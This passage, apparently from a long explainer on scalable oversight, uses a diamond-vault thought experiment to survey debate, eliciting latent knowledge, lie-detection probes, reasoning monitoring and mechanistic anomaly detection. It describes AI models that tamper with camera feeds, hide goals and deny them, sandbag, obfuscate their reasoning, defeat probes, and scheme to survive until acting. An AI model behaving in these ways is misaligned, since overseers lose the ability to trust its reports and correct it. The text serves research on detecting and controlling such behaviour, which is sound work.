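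Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, deal with this by forbidding arguments that a few errors could overturn. Suppose a claim counts as true if a majority of published papers correctly support it, and Alice says that two thirds of them do. If the claim is false, at least one sixth of all the papers must be ones she has misrepresented. They lie among the two thirds she cited, so a random paper from that group exposes her with probability

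(1/6) / (2/3) = 1/4.

Checking ten random papers would expose her about 94 per cent of the time. If she says that 50 papers out of 99 support the claim, a single error changes the result, and Bob would have to check all 50. The new rule lets him win by showing that her argument is this fragile. The method also works when each supporting claim needs its own argument. If each claim rests on 99 others, five layers down there are about 9.5 billion claims, but Bob's chance of reaching a false one by sampling is at least 1 in 4⁵, or 1 in 1,024, so he can expect to find one in a few thousand attempts. On every question, each debater does best by being honest, whatever the other does.

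Under this rule, Alice loses the argument about the four hundred commands even if all her claims are true. She could win with a plan that has three barriers, claiming that each one alone would stop the burglar. If the diamond were in danger from the burglar, all three claims would be false, so checking any one of them would expose her. The rule therefore leads the owner to prefer plans with plenty of redundancy over intricate plans that happen to work. Li and colleagues proved that no other protocol can do substantially better if it uses human judgement only as a source of answers.

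### An explanation written after the fact

Even a correct argument for a plan may not explain why the plan worked. Barnes and Christiano note that an honest debater may reach a conclusion through intuition or shortcuts and then have to build a different argument that the judge can follow. This is harmless if the argument proves that the diamond is safe.

A false explanation does harm when the overseer uses it to predict what will happen next time. Suppose the debaters agree that air pressure kept the burglar away from the diamond, when in fact the noise of the pumps scared him off. An overseer who believes them will expect the plan to work against a deaf burglar, but it will fail. Training can reward false explanations that accompany correct answers. In the experiments by Kenton and colleagues, the judge had to decide only whether the final answer was right, so a model could win with flawed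 reasoning that reached the correct answer.

An overseer can test an explanation by changing the parts it treats as important. If the forecast depends mainly on the pressure, the predictor should forecast trouble when the pumps run silently at a tenth of their power. If it still forecasts a good outcome, the explanation has left something out. Overseers can also wrongly believe they have understood an explanation, and comprehension audits try to detect this.

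### Ten reports that share one assumption

Collecting more explanations may not make up for a weak one, because they can all depend on the same mistaken assumption. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* considers AI agents that do safety research on their successors and write ten papers, each giving evidence that the next model is not scheming, meaning that it isn't secretly pursuing a hidden objective. The papers look convincing together, but they can all fail if they rest on the same wrong theory of how models behave, even if none contains a mistake in its own work.

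Suppose the SmartVault's owner commissions ten reports on a plan, and each is always right about a real success but wrong about a fake one half the time. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong about a fake is 1 in 1,024.

| How the ten reports err on the hard task | Fakes that all ten approve | Share of approved plans that are fakes |
|---|---|---|
| **Independently** | 0.1% | 9% |
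| **Independently, except for a 10% chance that a shared assumption fools them all** | 10.1% | 91% |
| **Always together** | 50% | 98% |

A modest chance that ten reports share a mistake removes almost all the benefit of having ten, and adding ninety more that rest on the same assumption would barely help.

AI research is especially prone to shared errors because copies of one model have the same training data and habits, and the people who review their work share biases. Training on human approval also leaves the errors that reviewers miss, just as penalizing the fakes a monitor catches leaves the ones it misses. Some errors will be unlike any a person would make. For example, an agent might reveal to a model that it is being tested by naming a file "scheming_test.py".

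Debate doesn't solve the problem, because it usually treats an argument as a deduction from separate claims, while here the overseer has to combine uncertain findings that depend on one another in unknown ways. One proposal is to have an agent condense a large body of research into a few new studies that people could examine closely, and to score those studies by how well another agent can predict the original conclusions from them. Before counting the reports, an overseer can also look for a single mistake that would make all of them wrong, and check for that mistake next.

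### When there are no steps to examine

Splitting, criticism and debate all need reasons that people can check one at a time. Barnes and Christiano distinguish between knowledge from step-by-step reasoning and knowledge from seeing many examples, and debate is designed to verify the first kind. An experienced doctor may be rightly confident that a patient is seriously ill without being able to write an argument that a layperson could check step by step.

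Suppose the SmartVault's predictor has learned from records of millions of nights in thousands of buildings, and somebody asks why command 213 has to follow command 212. The true answer may be that similar sequences turned out well in those records, a pattern the network stores across billions of numbers. Writing out the calculation wouldn't help. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that even when the AI's own calculation is short, a version people could check may have too many steps for the AI to produce.

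This possibility makes unexplained success a central problem for scalable oversight. The argument has five steps:

1. Learned predictors may forecast the results of actions that nobody can reason through.
2. Searching for actions with good forecasts may then produce better plans than any method that has to justify its plans in human-sized steps.
3. The forecasts concern measurements, so the search may pick a plan that tampers with them.
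4. Debaters can examine the reasons for a plan, but the main reason for this one is the predictor's forecast, and they can't break that down into smaller reasons.
5. The overseer must therefore trust the plan without knowing why the measurements will look good, or choose a plan with checkable reasons and give up whatever the better one offered.

An overseer can ease the other failures by checking more claims, hiring better judges or looking for evidence with different assumptions. None of this helps if there are no smaller claims to check. This problem also arises where people most need scalable oversight, which is in judging plans they don't understand.

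The Alignment Research Center makes the same case against relying on debate. It adds that debate may fail safely here, producing less capable systems rather than ones that tamper. But other developers might use the opaque plans anyway, and without coordination, a large enough competitive disadvantage could itself be catastrophic.

Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, give a reason to expect this situation often. They argue that a powerful AI's advantage over people is probably mostly knowledge of the world that people lack, rather than the ability to do enormous calculations, as earlier theory assumes. Computers of any kind are unlikely to efficiently solve the hardest cases of problems such as predicting the shapes of proteins. When an AI appears to do so, as AlphaFold did, it has probably learned something about the cases that nature produces.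 Proofs that a weak judge can check a vast calculation don't show that the judge can check knowledge of that kind.

They also studied how debaters learn from a judge whose standards they don't know at first. For any number d greater than 1, there are problems that a learner can master with d mistakes if the judge never errs. If the judge errs k times, the learner's mistakes can grow in proportion to d × k. In ordinary learning from labelled examples, k wrong labels add about k mistakes plus a smaller term. This is a worst case, but a judge who is nearly always right may still train a model that is often wrong.

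The second step of the argument is the easiest to doubt, because nobody has shown that the best plans generally lack an explanation simple enough for a person to understand. Some results that looked inexplicable were later explained. Krenn worked out his program's ten-dimensional design in a few days, and grandmasters learned ideas from AlphaZero. But they had reliable results to study first, which the SmartVault's owner lacks. If the missing knowledge is inside the predictor, the owner may have to question the predictor to get it.

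### Whether the gap is only one of cost

*Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* argues that people focus too much on actions that nobody could ever understand. More often, people could understand any one action given enough time, but the AI takes too many actions for that. A company with 100 hours of expert time a day and 10,000 actions to review can spend 36 seconds on each. Critics and debates help by letting the expert learn more in those 36 seconds.

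The essay adds that much of the danger comes from early systems that aren't much smarter than people. It argues that such a system is unlikely to be able to take a dangerous action that would escape notice if the developer spent the project's whole budget examining that action. The developer may also be able to spend more time on each action than people expect. If stronger models learn from fewer examples, a developer could collect a small number of very careful judgements instead of many hasty ones.

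Understanding an action may also require less than it seems. In the discussion below the essay, one reader asks what it would mean to understand a single left turn by an AI that solves mazes. The reply is that nobody needs to understand the turn. If the turns have no harmful side effects, it is enough to see where the path ends and how long it took. A reviewer of AI-written code does need to understand parts of the program and its tests, but only well enough to judge how good the change is, not to have written it.

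This is a strong reply for most of the work that models do now, and the Alignment Research Center allows that the deeper problem may stay manageable for a long time, perhaps even with fairly superhuman systems. The essay concedes that some actions could be too subtle to explain within any budget. An overseer can get some idea of which situation applies by giving reviewers an hour, a day and a week on past cases with known outcomes. If their verdicts keep improving, it is worth giving them more time. If their verdicts stop improving while still well short of the truth, the reviewers are missing something that more time alone won't provide.

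## Asking the model what it knows

Suppose one of the four hundred commands swaps the live camera feed for a stored picture, and the burglar then takes the diamond. The predictor must take the swap into account to forecast the footage, even though the footage shows no trace of it. An owner who can't follow the commands may still be able to learn from the predictor that the camera has stopped showing the room. That simple fact would be enough to reject the plan, even if the owner didn't know how the swap worked.

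*Eliciting latent knowledge*, or ELK, is the problem of getting a model to report such facts. Christiano and colleagues restrict it to cases where the model understands the question, the true answer is unambiguous and the model has the information to give it. This excludes mistakes that the model shares with its overseer. KataGo lost to the ring of stones because it misjudged the position, so questioning it would probably not have produced a warning.

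The overseer also has to ask about something the predictor needed to work out. After the swap, the picture no longer depends on the diamond, so the predictor can forecast it without calculating whether the burglar reaches the pedestal. It must still account for the swap, so "Is the camera showing the room?" is a safer question than "Is the diamond there?"

### Two reporters that pass the same training

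The SmartVault's developer could try to get an answer in this way:

1. Take the trained predictor, whose calculation first works out what will happen and then turns the result into footage.
2. Add a *reporter*, a part that reads this calculation and answers questions.
3. Collect nights that people can judge with confidence. Christiano and colleagues suggest letting a weak AI run the vault, so that people can follow its actions and any tampering is obvious.
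4. Train the reporter to match people's answers about those nights.
5. Ask it about a night that nobody can judge.

The developer hopes that training will produce a *direct translator*, which answers from the predictor's record of events. The predictor might track what is at every point in the room, while the owner thinks in terms such as "on the pedestal" or "in the burglar's bag". A direct translator finds where the diamond is in that record and picks the phrase that fits.

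But training might produce a *human simulator* instead. This reporter uses only the actions and the footage and works out what a person who saw them would conclude.

| | Easy night | Hard night |
|---|---|---|
| **What happens** | The burglar tapes a photograph over the lens and takes the diamond | One of four hundred commands swaps the camera feed, and the burglar takes the diamond |
| **What the footage shows** | A diamond, with tape along one edge | A diamond |
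| **Is the camera showing the room? A person's answer** | No | Yes |
| **The direct translator's answer** | No | No |
| **The human simulator's answer** | No | Yes |

The developer can train only on easy nights, when the two reporters give the same answers and so earn the same scores. Nobody can tell from those scores which reporter the training has produced.

The difference matters a great deal on the hard task, where the odds that an apparent success is false start at 100 to 1. A perfect direct translator would expose every fake, while a human simulator would expose none, because its answers follow from footage the owner has already seen and approved. If the owner is 90 per cent sure that the reporter is a direct translator, an all-clear lowers the odds only to 10 to 1 (100 × 0.1), so about 91 per cent of the plans that pass are still fakes. The owner would have to be 99 per cent sure just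 to reach even odds.

### Why labelling errors favour the simulator

Suppose the developer has labels for 1,000 nights, and on five of them a good forgery fooled the labeller. A direct translator matches 995 labels, because it gives the true answer on those five nights. A human simulator matches all 1,000, because it repeats the labeller's mistakes. Training rewards matching the labels, so it favours the simulator.

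Deleting the five nights only makes the direct translator and the simulator tie again. But if the owner finds out what really happened on those nights, perhaps with the thermal tester, and corrects the labels, the direct translator matches all 1,000 labels and the simulator of that person matches 995. The most useful training cases are therefore ones that would fool a person but whose true answer somebody has learned another way.

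### Two of ARC's remedies

The Alignment Research Center looked for a training method by playing a game. One researcher, the builder, proposes a method, and another, the breaker, describes a situation in which it would produce a bad reporter. The situation must be possible but need not be likely. A counterexample therefore shows that a method isn't guaranteed to work, though it might still work in practice. Christiano and colleagues thought it plausible at first sight that even the simple five-step procedure would produce an honest reporter.

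One proposed remedy is to have a person run the vault and try to fool other people. The operator knows what they did, so they can label what happened that night. Suppose a person could think of a hundred weaknesses in the camera's software. The operator exploits number 9, while the people watching check for numbers 12, 17 and 90 and see nothing wrong. A reporter that simulates the people watching gets this night wrong, while a direct translator gets it right.

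The counterexample is a better simulator. It imitates a person who patiently checks for all hundred weaknesses, so it matches the operator's labels whenever the predictor detects the trick. It fails only when the SmartVault uses a trick that no person could have thought of, such as one that relies on an unknown physical effect in computer chips. No operator could have put that trick into the training data. AI assistants could teach the operator more tricks, but the predictor may still have learned some that the assistants can't explain with a practical amount of effort.

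Another remedy is to penalise complicated reporters. A human simulator has to contain a model of how people reason about the world, while a direct translator only has to map the predictor's terms to human ones. If the simulator takes a million numbers to specify and the translator takes ten thousand, the penalty selects the translator, which is the honest reporter.

The penalty fails if the predictor is large and strange enough. The simulator's size depends on how people think, so it stays at a million numbers, but the dictionary grows with the predictor. A predictor that tracks atoms might need a very long entry for "diamond", and one that uses concepts with no human equivalent might need an even longer one. Once the dictionary exceeds a million numbers, the penalty selects the simulator.

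Christiano and colleagues were more hopeful about penalising computing time. A direct translator can reuse conclusions the predictor has already reached, while a simulator has to redo a person's reasoning for each question. They couldn't rule out that, with hard enough training cases, this saving would make the penalty favour the direct translator.

### Probes

A probe is a much smaller reporter. While a model processes a word, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. Write the list as h. The simplest probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

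p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b))).

Here w holds the weights and b is a constant. To build a lie detector, a researcher collects activations from true and false statements and, without changing the model, adjusts w and b until p is high for the false ones.

Using a probe this simple helps less than it seems to. The probe can't simulate a person on its own, but a language model trained on human writing probably already calculates what people would say, and the probe could pick up that calculation just as easily as the truth.

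In early experiments, Alex Mallen and colleagues trained "quirky" models to give wrong answers in certain contexts, as *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (Dingeto, 2026) recounts. Such a model might add correctly in most conversations but give wrong sums whenever a particular name appears. Using a simple tool, Mallen and colleagues could read the correct answer from the model's activations even when its output was wrong. Researchers have since used the same models to test anomaly detection.

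### A large set of lies

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, asked whether a probe trained on obvious lies could detect lies that nobody could identify from the text. They assembled 163,016 conversations, half of which contain a statement that the conversation shows to be false. For example, a tool returns one result and the model tells the user another. People can label such lies without knowing anything about the model, so this corresponds to training a reporter on cases that people can judge for themselves.

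They first tested the probes on AI agents instructed to do a hidden task alongside the user's. After each step, they asked the agent whether it had done anything the user hadn't requested, filled in the answer themselves, and compared the probe's scores for "yes" and "no". The best probes ranked sabotage above honest work with an AUROC of 0.987 on one set of tasks and 0.980 on another (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). The best language models that read only the agent's visible actions scored 0.977 and 0.976 and cost far more to run.

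When Hollinsworth and colleagues allowed false alarms on 1 per cent of honest steps, the difference was larger. On one large model, their best probe caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the sabotage steps than a strong text monitor did. Even that rate is awkward for long plans, because a SmartVault plan with four hundred honest commands would set off about four false alarms.

The tests on hidden goals are closer to ELK. Eight versions of one model had each learned to pursue a secret goal, such as inventing citations in answers about AI safety, and to deny having it. The researchers compared a model's denial of its own goal with its denial of a goal it didn't have. The two denials can be worded identically, so researchers can only tell them apart by examining the model's internals.

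The probes scored between 0.904 and 0.997 on five models, 0.81 and 0.83 on two others, and only 0.63 on one that secretly did badly at mathematics. These results are still much better than those of Alan Cooney and colleagues, who had earlier found probes ineffective in the same setting.

A far simpler method did about as well as the main probe. The researchers asked each model whether it had answered truthfully and compared the probabilities it assigned to an admission and a denial. The median score across the eight models was 0.913, against 0.908 for the probe. These probabilities can therefore reveal an untruthful answer even when the model's written reply denies it. An overseer with access to them should check them before building a probe.

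One of the eight models steered business customers towards a fictional computing company but behaved normally with free users. With a false alarm rate of 2 per cent, the probe caught 94 per cent of the model's lies when it denied this goal to business customers, but only 2 per cent when it gave free users the same denial, which is no better than the false alarm rate. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model takes on a different persona with free users, and that this persona in some sense doesn't believe it has the goal. They explain the poor result on mathematics similarly. The score there rose to 0.93 once the conversation contained an example of the hidden behaviour.

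The explanation may be right, but it makes it hard to interpret a probe that detects no lie. The model may be honest, the probe may have missed a lie, or the model may hold the relevant belief only in other situations. An owner who questions the SmartVault in a calm test the next morning may get a sincere answer that doesn't describe how it behaves during a break-in.

The figures for the business customers are among the best in the study, so they make a generous test case. Suppose a probe catches 94 per cent of fakes and wrongly rejects 2 per cent of real successes. On the hard task, fakes outnumber real successes by 100 to 1 before the probe is applied and by about 6 to 1 among the plans that pass (100 × 0.06 / 0.98), so 86 per cent of those plans are still fakes. If fakes and real successes were equally common beforehand, about 6 per cent of the plans that pass would be fakes.

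### Recognising the right answer among wrong ones

Dingeto adapted the concealed information test, a police method, for language models. In the police version, an examiner shows a suspect several possible details of a crime, only one of which is correct, and looks for a stronger physical reaction to that one. The suspect doesn't have to confess. Dingeto gave the models multiple-choice questions and looked at their activations for each option.

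The method starts with questions that the model answers correctly when it has no reason to hide anything. For each one, subtract the average activations for the wrong options from the activations for the right option. The average of these differences is a direction, w, that represents recognition. For a new question, each option j gets the score

r_j = x_j · w,

where x_j is the list of activations for that option. The option with the highest score is the one the model recognises.

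Suppose the SmartVault's language model outputs "The diamond is on its pedestal." If "on the pedestal" scores 0.2 and "in the burglar's bag" scores 1.4, the gap suggests that the model is withholding information about where the diamond is. If every option scores about 0.2, the model probably doesn't have that information.

Dingeto tried this on eight models that were told to answer wrongly. The method recovered the hidden answer 70 to 87 per cent of the time, compared with 28 to 40 per cent on questions the models didn't know the answer to and 25 per cent for guessing. It also worked on models that were trained to hide answers. One of these, built by other researchers, gave its real answers only after a password, and the method recovered 93 per cent of them.

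At deployment, the overseer has the harder task of deciding whether a wrong answer hides knowledge or reflects ignorance. The gap between scores separated the two with an AUROC of 0.72 on a model Dingeto had trained and 0.89 on the password model. On the password model, a detector that used only outward behaviour scored 0.85, and combining the two raised the score to 0.93. Much of the evidence was visible in that model's behaviour because it gave its false answers with low confidence. The internal reading helps most when a model hides its knowledge confidently.

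Dingeto also trained a model to defeat the method. The model kept its knowledge, but recognition dropped to the level for questions whose answers it had never known, even when measured with a probe fixed in advance. This result is relevant to the earlier disagreement about whether a detector that reads internal activity would keep working after a model is trained against it. Dingeto withdrew an earlier finding that a fixed probe did keep working. The training targeted the probe directly, so ordinary training for reward might weaken it less.

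Even without such an attack, a low score doesn't prove that the model lacks the knowledge. After one method of making a model forget hazardous material, recognition fell from 85 to 39 per cent, close to the 35 per cent for unknown questions. Dingeto treats this as evidence that the knowledge was gone, but accepts that a little retraining can bring some of it back. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examined publicly available models treated with such methods and found that most of the methods seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it.

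The method also needs a list of possible answers. The owner can write "on the pedestal" and "in the burglar's bag", but if the SmartVault has done something nobody imagined, the right answer won't be on the list.

### Written reasoning as evidence

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and an overseer can read it without special tools. If the SmartVault wrote that it would swap the camera feed because it couldn't stop the burglar, the owner would have very strong evidence of tampering. Reasoning that mentions no trick is weaker evidence that there was none, and its value depends on how often the model cheats without mentioning it.

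Training can unintentionally make a model less likely to mention its cheating. In one small Google training run, a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning, and the share of unmentioned cheating rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives this as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

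Suppose fake and real successes are equally common, and the reasoning behind a real success never mentions cheating. Before the penalty, the odds that a success was fake when its reasoning didn't mention cheating would have been 0.112 to 1, or about 10 per cent. After the penalty, the figure would have been 27 per cent, but an overseer who didn't know about the penalty would have kept relying on the lower one. If cheating rose by 26 per cent, as signs of it in the solutions did, cheating that the reasoning didn't mention roughly quadrupled (1.26 × 36.4 / 11.2).

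Some models can also control what they write in their reasoning. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro does this better than any other current model, and that nobody knew this when it was released because the benchmark that measures the ability didn't exist yet. This ability makes clean reasoning less reassuring, though a model that has it may not use it to deceive.

A model may also not need to write its reasoning down. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without spelling out the steps, and that OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither change requires a penalty on the reasoning, because models that can do more in a single pass write less of it down.

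### Turning internal activity into text

If the important steps happen inside the model, an overseer would want to read those too. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool for this, built from two copies of the model under study. One copy turns a list of activations into a written description. The other receives only the description and tries to rebuild the activations. Training rewards both copies for an accurate reconstruction, so the description has to carry information about the original activations.

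This avoids one weakness of the reporter, because people don't label anything, so their mistakes can't favour a human simulator. The descriptions became more informative during training on three Claude models. In pre-release checks on Claude Opus 4.6, they also revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. Other methods supported these findings.

But the training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true. CycleGAN met a similar requirement by hiding the photograph in the map. A description could likewise encode details in its wording while its plain meaning was wrong. The evidence so far suggests the plain meaning is often informative, but it doesn't show that an overseer can rely on it in a particular case.

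Anthropic's own assessment in December 2026 was similarly mixed. Lindsey writes that translating a model's internal activity into text is proving workable, and that tools that do this are becoming the basis of monitors the company runs in production. But they aren't yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

### Facts that people cannot check

All these experiments rely on facts that somebody could verify. Dingeto used exam questions with known answers, and Hollinsworth and colleagues knew which goals the models had learned. But ELK matters most when nobody can supply the answer.

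One test in *Telling FIBS* comes closer than the others. Hollinsworth and colleagues asked models developed in China 90 politically sensitive questions, on which such models often make false statements. They imagined an overseer who had only similar models to help and would therefore miss the falsehoods. The probes scored at least 0.98 on every model except the smallest, although they were trained mainly on lies that were evident from the conversation itself.

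That is an impressive result, but plenty of people outside the imagined overseer's circle know the true answers, and their writing may well have been in the models' training data, so a probe could have succeeded by detecting what a well-informed person would say. The same applies to the exam questions. These studies show that a detector can find the right answer when the model states a wrong one, but not that it can do so when no person knows the answer, which is when a direct translator and a human simulator would respond differently.

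The SmartVault's owner could run a more demanding test. Suppose experts approved the footage from 200 past nights, and the thermal tester later showed that the diamond was glass on 40 of them. The owner keeps the tester's results out of training and asks the reporter about all 200 nights. A reporter that simulated those experts would miss all 40 fakes. If the owner's reporter flags 35 of them with few false alarms, it must be using something the experts lacked.

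The model might still be simulating a better expert, so the owner would want to repeat the test with tricks that fooled better experts. Each repetition needs a measurement that eventually reveals the truth, but no measurement has revealed the tricks that matter most.

Until somebody closes that gap, an alarm from a reporter or a probe is more useful than an all-clear. The owner can follow up an alarm by asking which command touched the camera, having an engineer examine that command and sending somebody into the vault. If the alarm was false, the owner has wasted an inspection.

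## Testing whether the success came about in the usual way

Suppose the SmartVault's owner can't follow the four hundred commands and doesn't trust the reporter's answers. The owner can still use *mechanistic anomaly detection* (MAD), which needs only the predictor and records of nights after which somebody examined the diamond and found it in place. MAD checks whether the predictor used the same internal process to forecast a diamond on camera as it did on those nights. If not, the owner gets a warning, but it doesn't explain the commands or reveal where the diamond is.

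### The 2022 proposal

The Alignment Research Center proposed MAD in 2022 as a way to solve ELK. The proposal starts from the fact that the predictor forecasts a diamond on the nights in D. This fact needs explaining because a picture of a diamond is a very specific pattern. Millions of pixels must have the right values, images from different camera angles must be consistent, and the stone must look the same from one frame to the next. Something in the predictor's calculation has to produce this pattern.

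The predictor forecasts a steady diamond because training made it match reality, and real diamonds stay where they are. That explanation relies on the predictor's history. A *mechanistic explanation* leaves the history out and shows how the network calculates this particular forecast from its inputs and its weights, which are the numbers that training adjusted.

The test on x* is whether the explanation for D also accounts for the forecast there. It doesn't in the earlier example, where a thief swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames. ARC also considers a replica that matches the diamond down to the position of every atom. The ordinary explanation still fails, because atoms normally stay in place by resisting small disturbances, whereas here a huge disturbance happened to leave the arrangement unchanged. ARC suspects that nobody could steal the diamond without breaking that explanation.

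MAD might also catch a model that has behaved well so far from bad motives. Suppose a model has a goal its developer doesn't share, and has worked out that it must predict accurately to survive. On D, its forecasts vary because its beliefs about the vault vary, while its decision to answer honestly stays fixed. Then, in one case, it concludes that a false forecast would serve its goal better. The same parts of the network may be active, but the forecast now depends on the model's strategy, which the explanation for D doesn't cover. The developer could then shut the model down and retrain it on that case, although ARC accepts that in some settings even a temporary shutdown could cause a catastrophe.

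### Unusual nights and unusual reasons

Flagging every night that looks unlike the nights in D, as banks flag unusual card payments, would often give the SmartVault's owner the wrong answer. If decorators paint the vault bright green, the footage will resemble nothing in D, but MAD should pass that night if the predictor still forecasts the diamond as it always has, from light reflecting off a stone that nobody moved. MAD should flag a night on which one command swaps the camera feed, even if the room, the burglar and nearly all the commands are familiar.

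Neyman gives a small example in which anybody can see both reasons. A program receives three positive whole numbers, a, b and c, and outputs 1 if

max(a, b) = max(b, c).

For 3, 7 and 5, both sides equal 7 because b is the largest number. For 7, 3 and 7, both sides equal 7 because a and c happen to be equal. The output is 1 in both cases, so it doesn't show which reason applies. If the numbers come from a wide range, the first reason applies to about a third of random inputs and the second hardly ever does. An explanation that mentions only the first reason accounts for the output on 3, 7 and 5 but not on 7, 3 and 7.

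### The procedure

A large network probably has many reasons for forecasting a safe diamond, and the owner won't know which of them are bad. Some may even involve tampering, because the owner can't be certain that every night in D was clean. ARC's procedure allows for this:

1. Find an explanation of why the diamond looks safe on D, divided into separate reasons.
2. Choose a number ε that is larger than the share of D's apparent successes that could have a bad reason behind them.
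3. Keep every partial explanation, meaning every selection of reasons, that covers at least 1 − ε of the apparent successes in D.
4. Check each of these against x*. If any of them fails to account for the diamond's appearance there, flag x*.

The selection made up of all the good reasons must be among those the owner keeps, because it leaves out less than ε. The owner can't tell which of the kept selections it is, so x* has to satisfy all of them.

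Suppose the diamond looks safe in D for one of three reasons. On 90% of the nights nobody tries to steal it, on 9.99% somebody tries and the SmartVault stops them, and on 0.01% somebody has tampered with the camera. The owner doesn't know which reason applies on which night, but believes that bad reasons account for less than one night in 1,000 and so sets ε to 0.001. A partial explanation must therefore cover at least 99.9% of the nights.

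| Reasons included | Share of D covered | Kept? | Accounts for a stopped theft? | Accounts for tampering? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **All three** | 1.0000 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **No theft, theft stopped** | 0.9999 | Yes | Yes | No |
| **No theft, tampering** | 0.9001 | No | – | – |
| **Theft stopped, tampering** | 0.1000 | No | – | – |

No single reason covers enough, so the owner keeps only the first two rows. If the SmartVault stops a thief on x*, both rows account for the picture and the procedure raises no alarm. If it instead tampers with the camera, the second row doesn't account for the picture and the procedure flags the night. In a real network, a partial explanation might account for only part of a forecast, so the procedure uses the smallest part that any of the partial explanations accounts for.

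The choice of ε matters, but any value from 0.0001 to just under 0.0999 gives the same verdicts here. With a smaller value, every explanation would have to include tampering, so tampered nights would pass. With ε at 0.1, "no theft" would be a sufficient explanation by itself, and the procedure would wrongly flag every stopped theft. The procedure also wrongly flags a good method that is rare in D or missing from it.

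An owner can support a value of ε by inspecting nights at random. If the AI acted for bad reasons on one night in 1,000, an owner who inspected 3,000 nights would have only about a 5 per cent chance of missing every bad one. An owner who has done that many thorough inspections and found nothing wrong can use ε = 0.001 with some confidence.

The procedure also depends on how the explanation divides into reasons. If "no theft" split into 1,000 equally common reasons, each would cover 0.0009 of the nights. The owner could drop any one of them and still cover 0.9991, so the procedure would flag every quiet night. A smaller ε, such as 0.0005, would solve this, because it is below 0.0009 but above the 0.0001 for tampering. ARC's other remedy is to have the AI choose plans whose reasons occur about as often as they do in D. No remedy would help if an explanation could pick out individual nights,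 because the owner could always drop the one reason that covered x*.

### Planted backdoors as a test

Nobody can yet produce the explanation that the first step requires, so experiments have used cruder ways of comparing mechanisms. These experiments need cases where somebody knows that a different mechanism is at work, and a backdoored model provides one whenever its trigger appears. To make the test difficult, ARC suggests that the defender commit to a detection method before the attacker chooses how to plant the backdoor. If the defender won reliably, ARC would consider that significant evidence that people can tell mechanisms apart.

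The defender sees the input that contains the trigger and only has to recognise it as abnormal. ARC expects this to be far easier than examining a model in advance to find out whether it has a backdoor. An overseer judging x* has the easier task, because x* has already happened.

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* tests whether trusted cases can explain a model's output on a new case. The method makes many small random changes to the model's weights and records how much each change alters the model's loss, a measure of error, on a trusted case and on the new one. The new case has no known right answer, so the method measures loss there against the model's original answer. If the model relies on the same mechanism for both cases, their losses should rise and fall together. In the SmartVault, a change that disrupted how the predictor handles reflected light would spoil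 its forecasts for ordinary nights but might not affect its forecast of a swapped picture.

The theory behind the method is that a hidden mechanism has to leave normal behaviour unchanged, so it must rely mostly on directions in which the weights can change without affecting performance on trusted cases. A case that depends on those directions will correlate weakly with the trusted ones.

The method did very well on a language model with 2 billion parameters. One backdoor made the model reply with a hateful message whenever a certain tag appeared. Another did the same when a short biography implied that the user was a software engineer. For a third, the researchers added a training penalty that made the model's activations look alike with and without the trigger. The table gives AUROC scores.

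| Backdoor | Best of four detectors that read activations | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|
| **Tag, after 1,024 training examples** | 0.834 | 0.999 |
| **Tag, after 4,096 training examples** | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| **Software engineer** | 0.761 | 0.982 |
| **Activations trained to look normal** | 0.910 | 1.000 |

On image models, the best version that could judge each case as it arrived scored 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the best existing defence, on a scale where 0.5 means no protection. When only one in 1,000 training images carried the trigger, the best scores fell to 0.63 and 0.59.

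The last row of the table is encouraging because the model had been trained to defeat a common kind of detector. But that training targeted activations, which the new method doesn't read. Nobody trained the model to keep its losses similar to those on the trusted cases, so the result doesn't show how the method would perform against such training. The method also takes more compute than reading activations once, and it needs cases in which people trust the mechanism as well as the output. The trusted set can include a few bad cases, since performance declined only gradually when up to 5 per cent of the set contained the same trigger.

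Even a detector with an AUROC of 0.982 leaves a lot of doubt on the hard task. Suppose the scores of real and fake successes follow two equally wide bell curves, and the owner accepts false alarms on 5 per cent of real successes. The detector would then miss about 9 per cent of the fakes. The odds that a success is fake would fall from 100 to 1 to about 10 to 1 (100 × 0.09 / 0.95), so 91 per cent of the plans that passed would still be fakes. To reach even odds at the same false-alarm rate, the detector would have to catch 99 per cent of the fakes.

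ARC considers backdoors more artificial than the distinction it wants to draw, and it has suggested tests that come closer. One uses the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules, in which a small pattern called a glider travels diagonally. Two sensors are 50 rows and 50 columns apart. In every training case where the second sensor fires exactly 200 steps after the first, one glider has passed both. A detector should recognise the case where two separate gliders happen to trigger the sensors 200 steps apart. The sensor readings are the same in both cases, like the camera's readings in the SmartVault, and nobody has planted anything in the model.

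### EleutherAI's quirky models

EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, tested MAD on Mallen and colleagues' "quirky" models. These models answer as well as they can when a question mentions Alice, but when it mentions Bob they use a fixed rule that is only sometimes right. The detector must identify which method produced an answer.

EleutherAI at first obtained an average AUROC of 0.95. But every normal test question contained the name Alice, so a detector could score well by picking up the name, regardless of how the model reached its answer. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) made the test harder by using sixteen names to which the model responds as it does to Alice and sixteen to which it responds as it does to Bob. The trusted set contained only easy questions with four of the Alice-like names, while the test set contained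 hard questions with other names of both kinds. The detectors did worse than before on most tasks, and much worse on some.

The detectors differed in what they measured:

- *Activations* are the same internal numbers that a probe reads.
- *Attribution* estimates how much the answer would change if somebody altered a particular part of the network.
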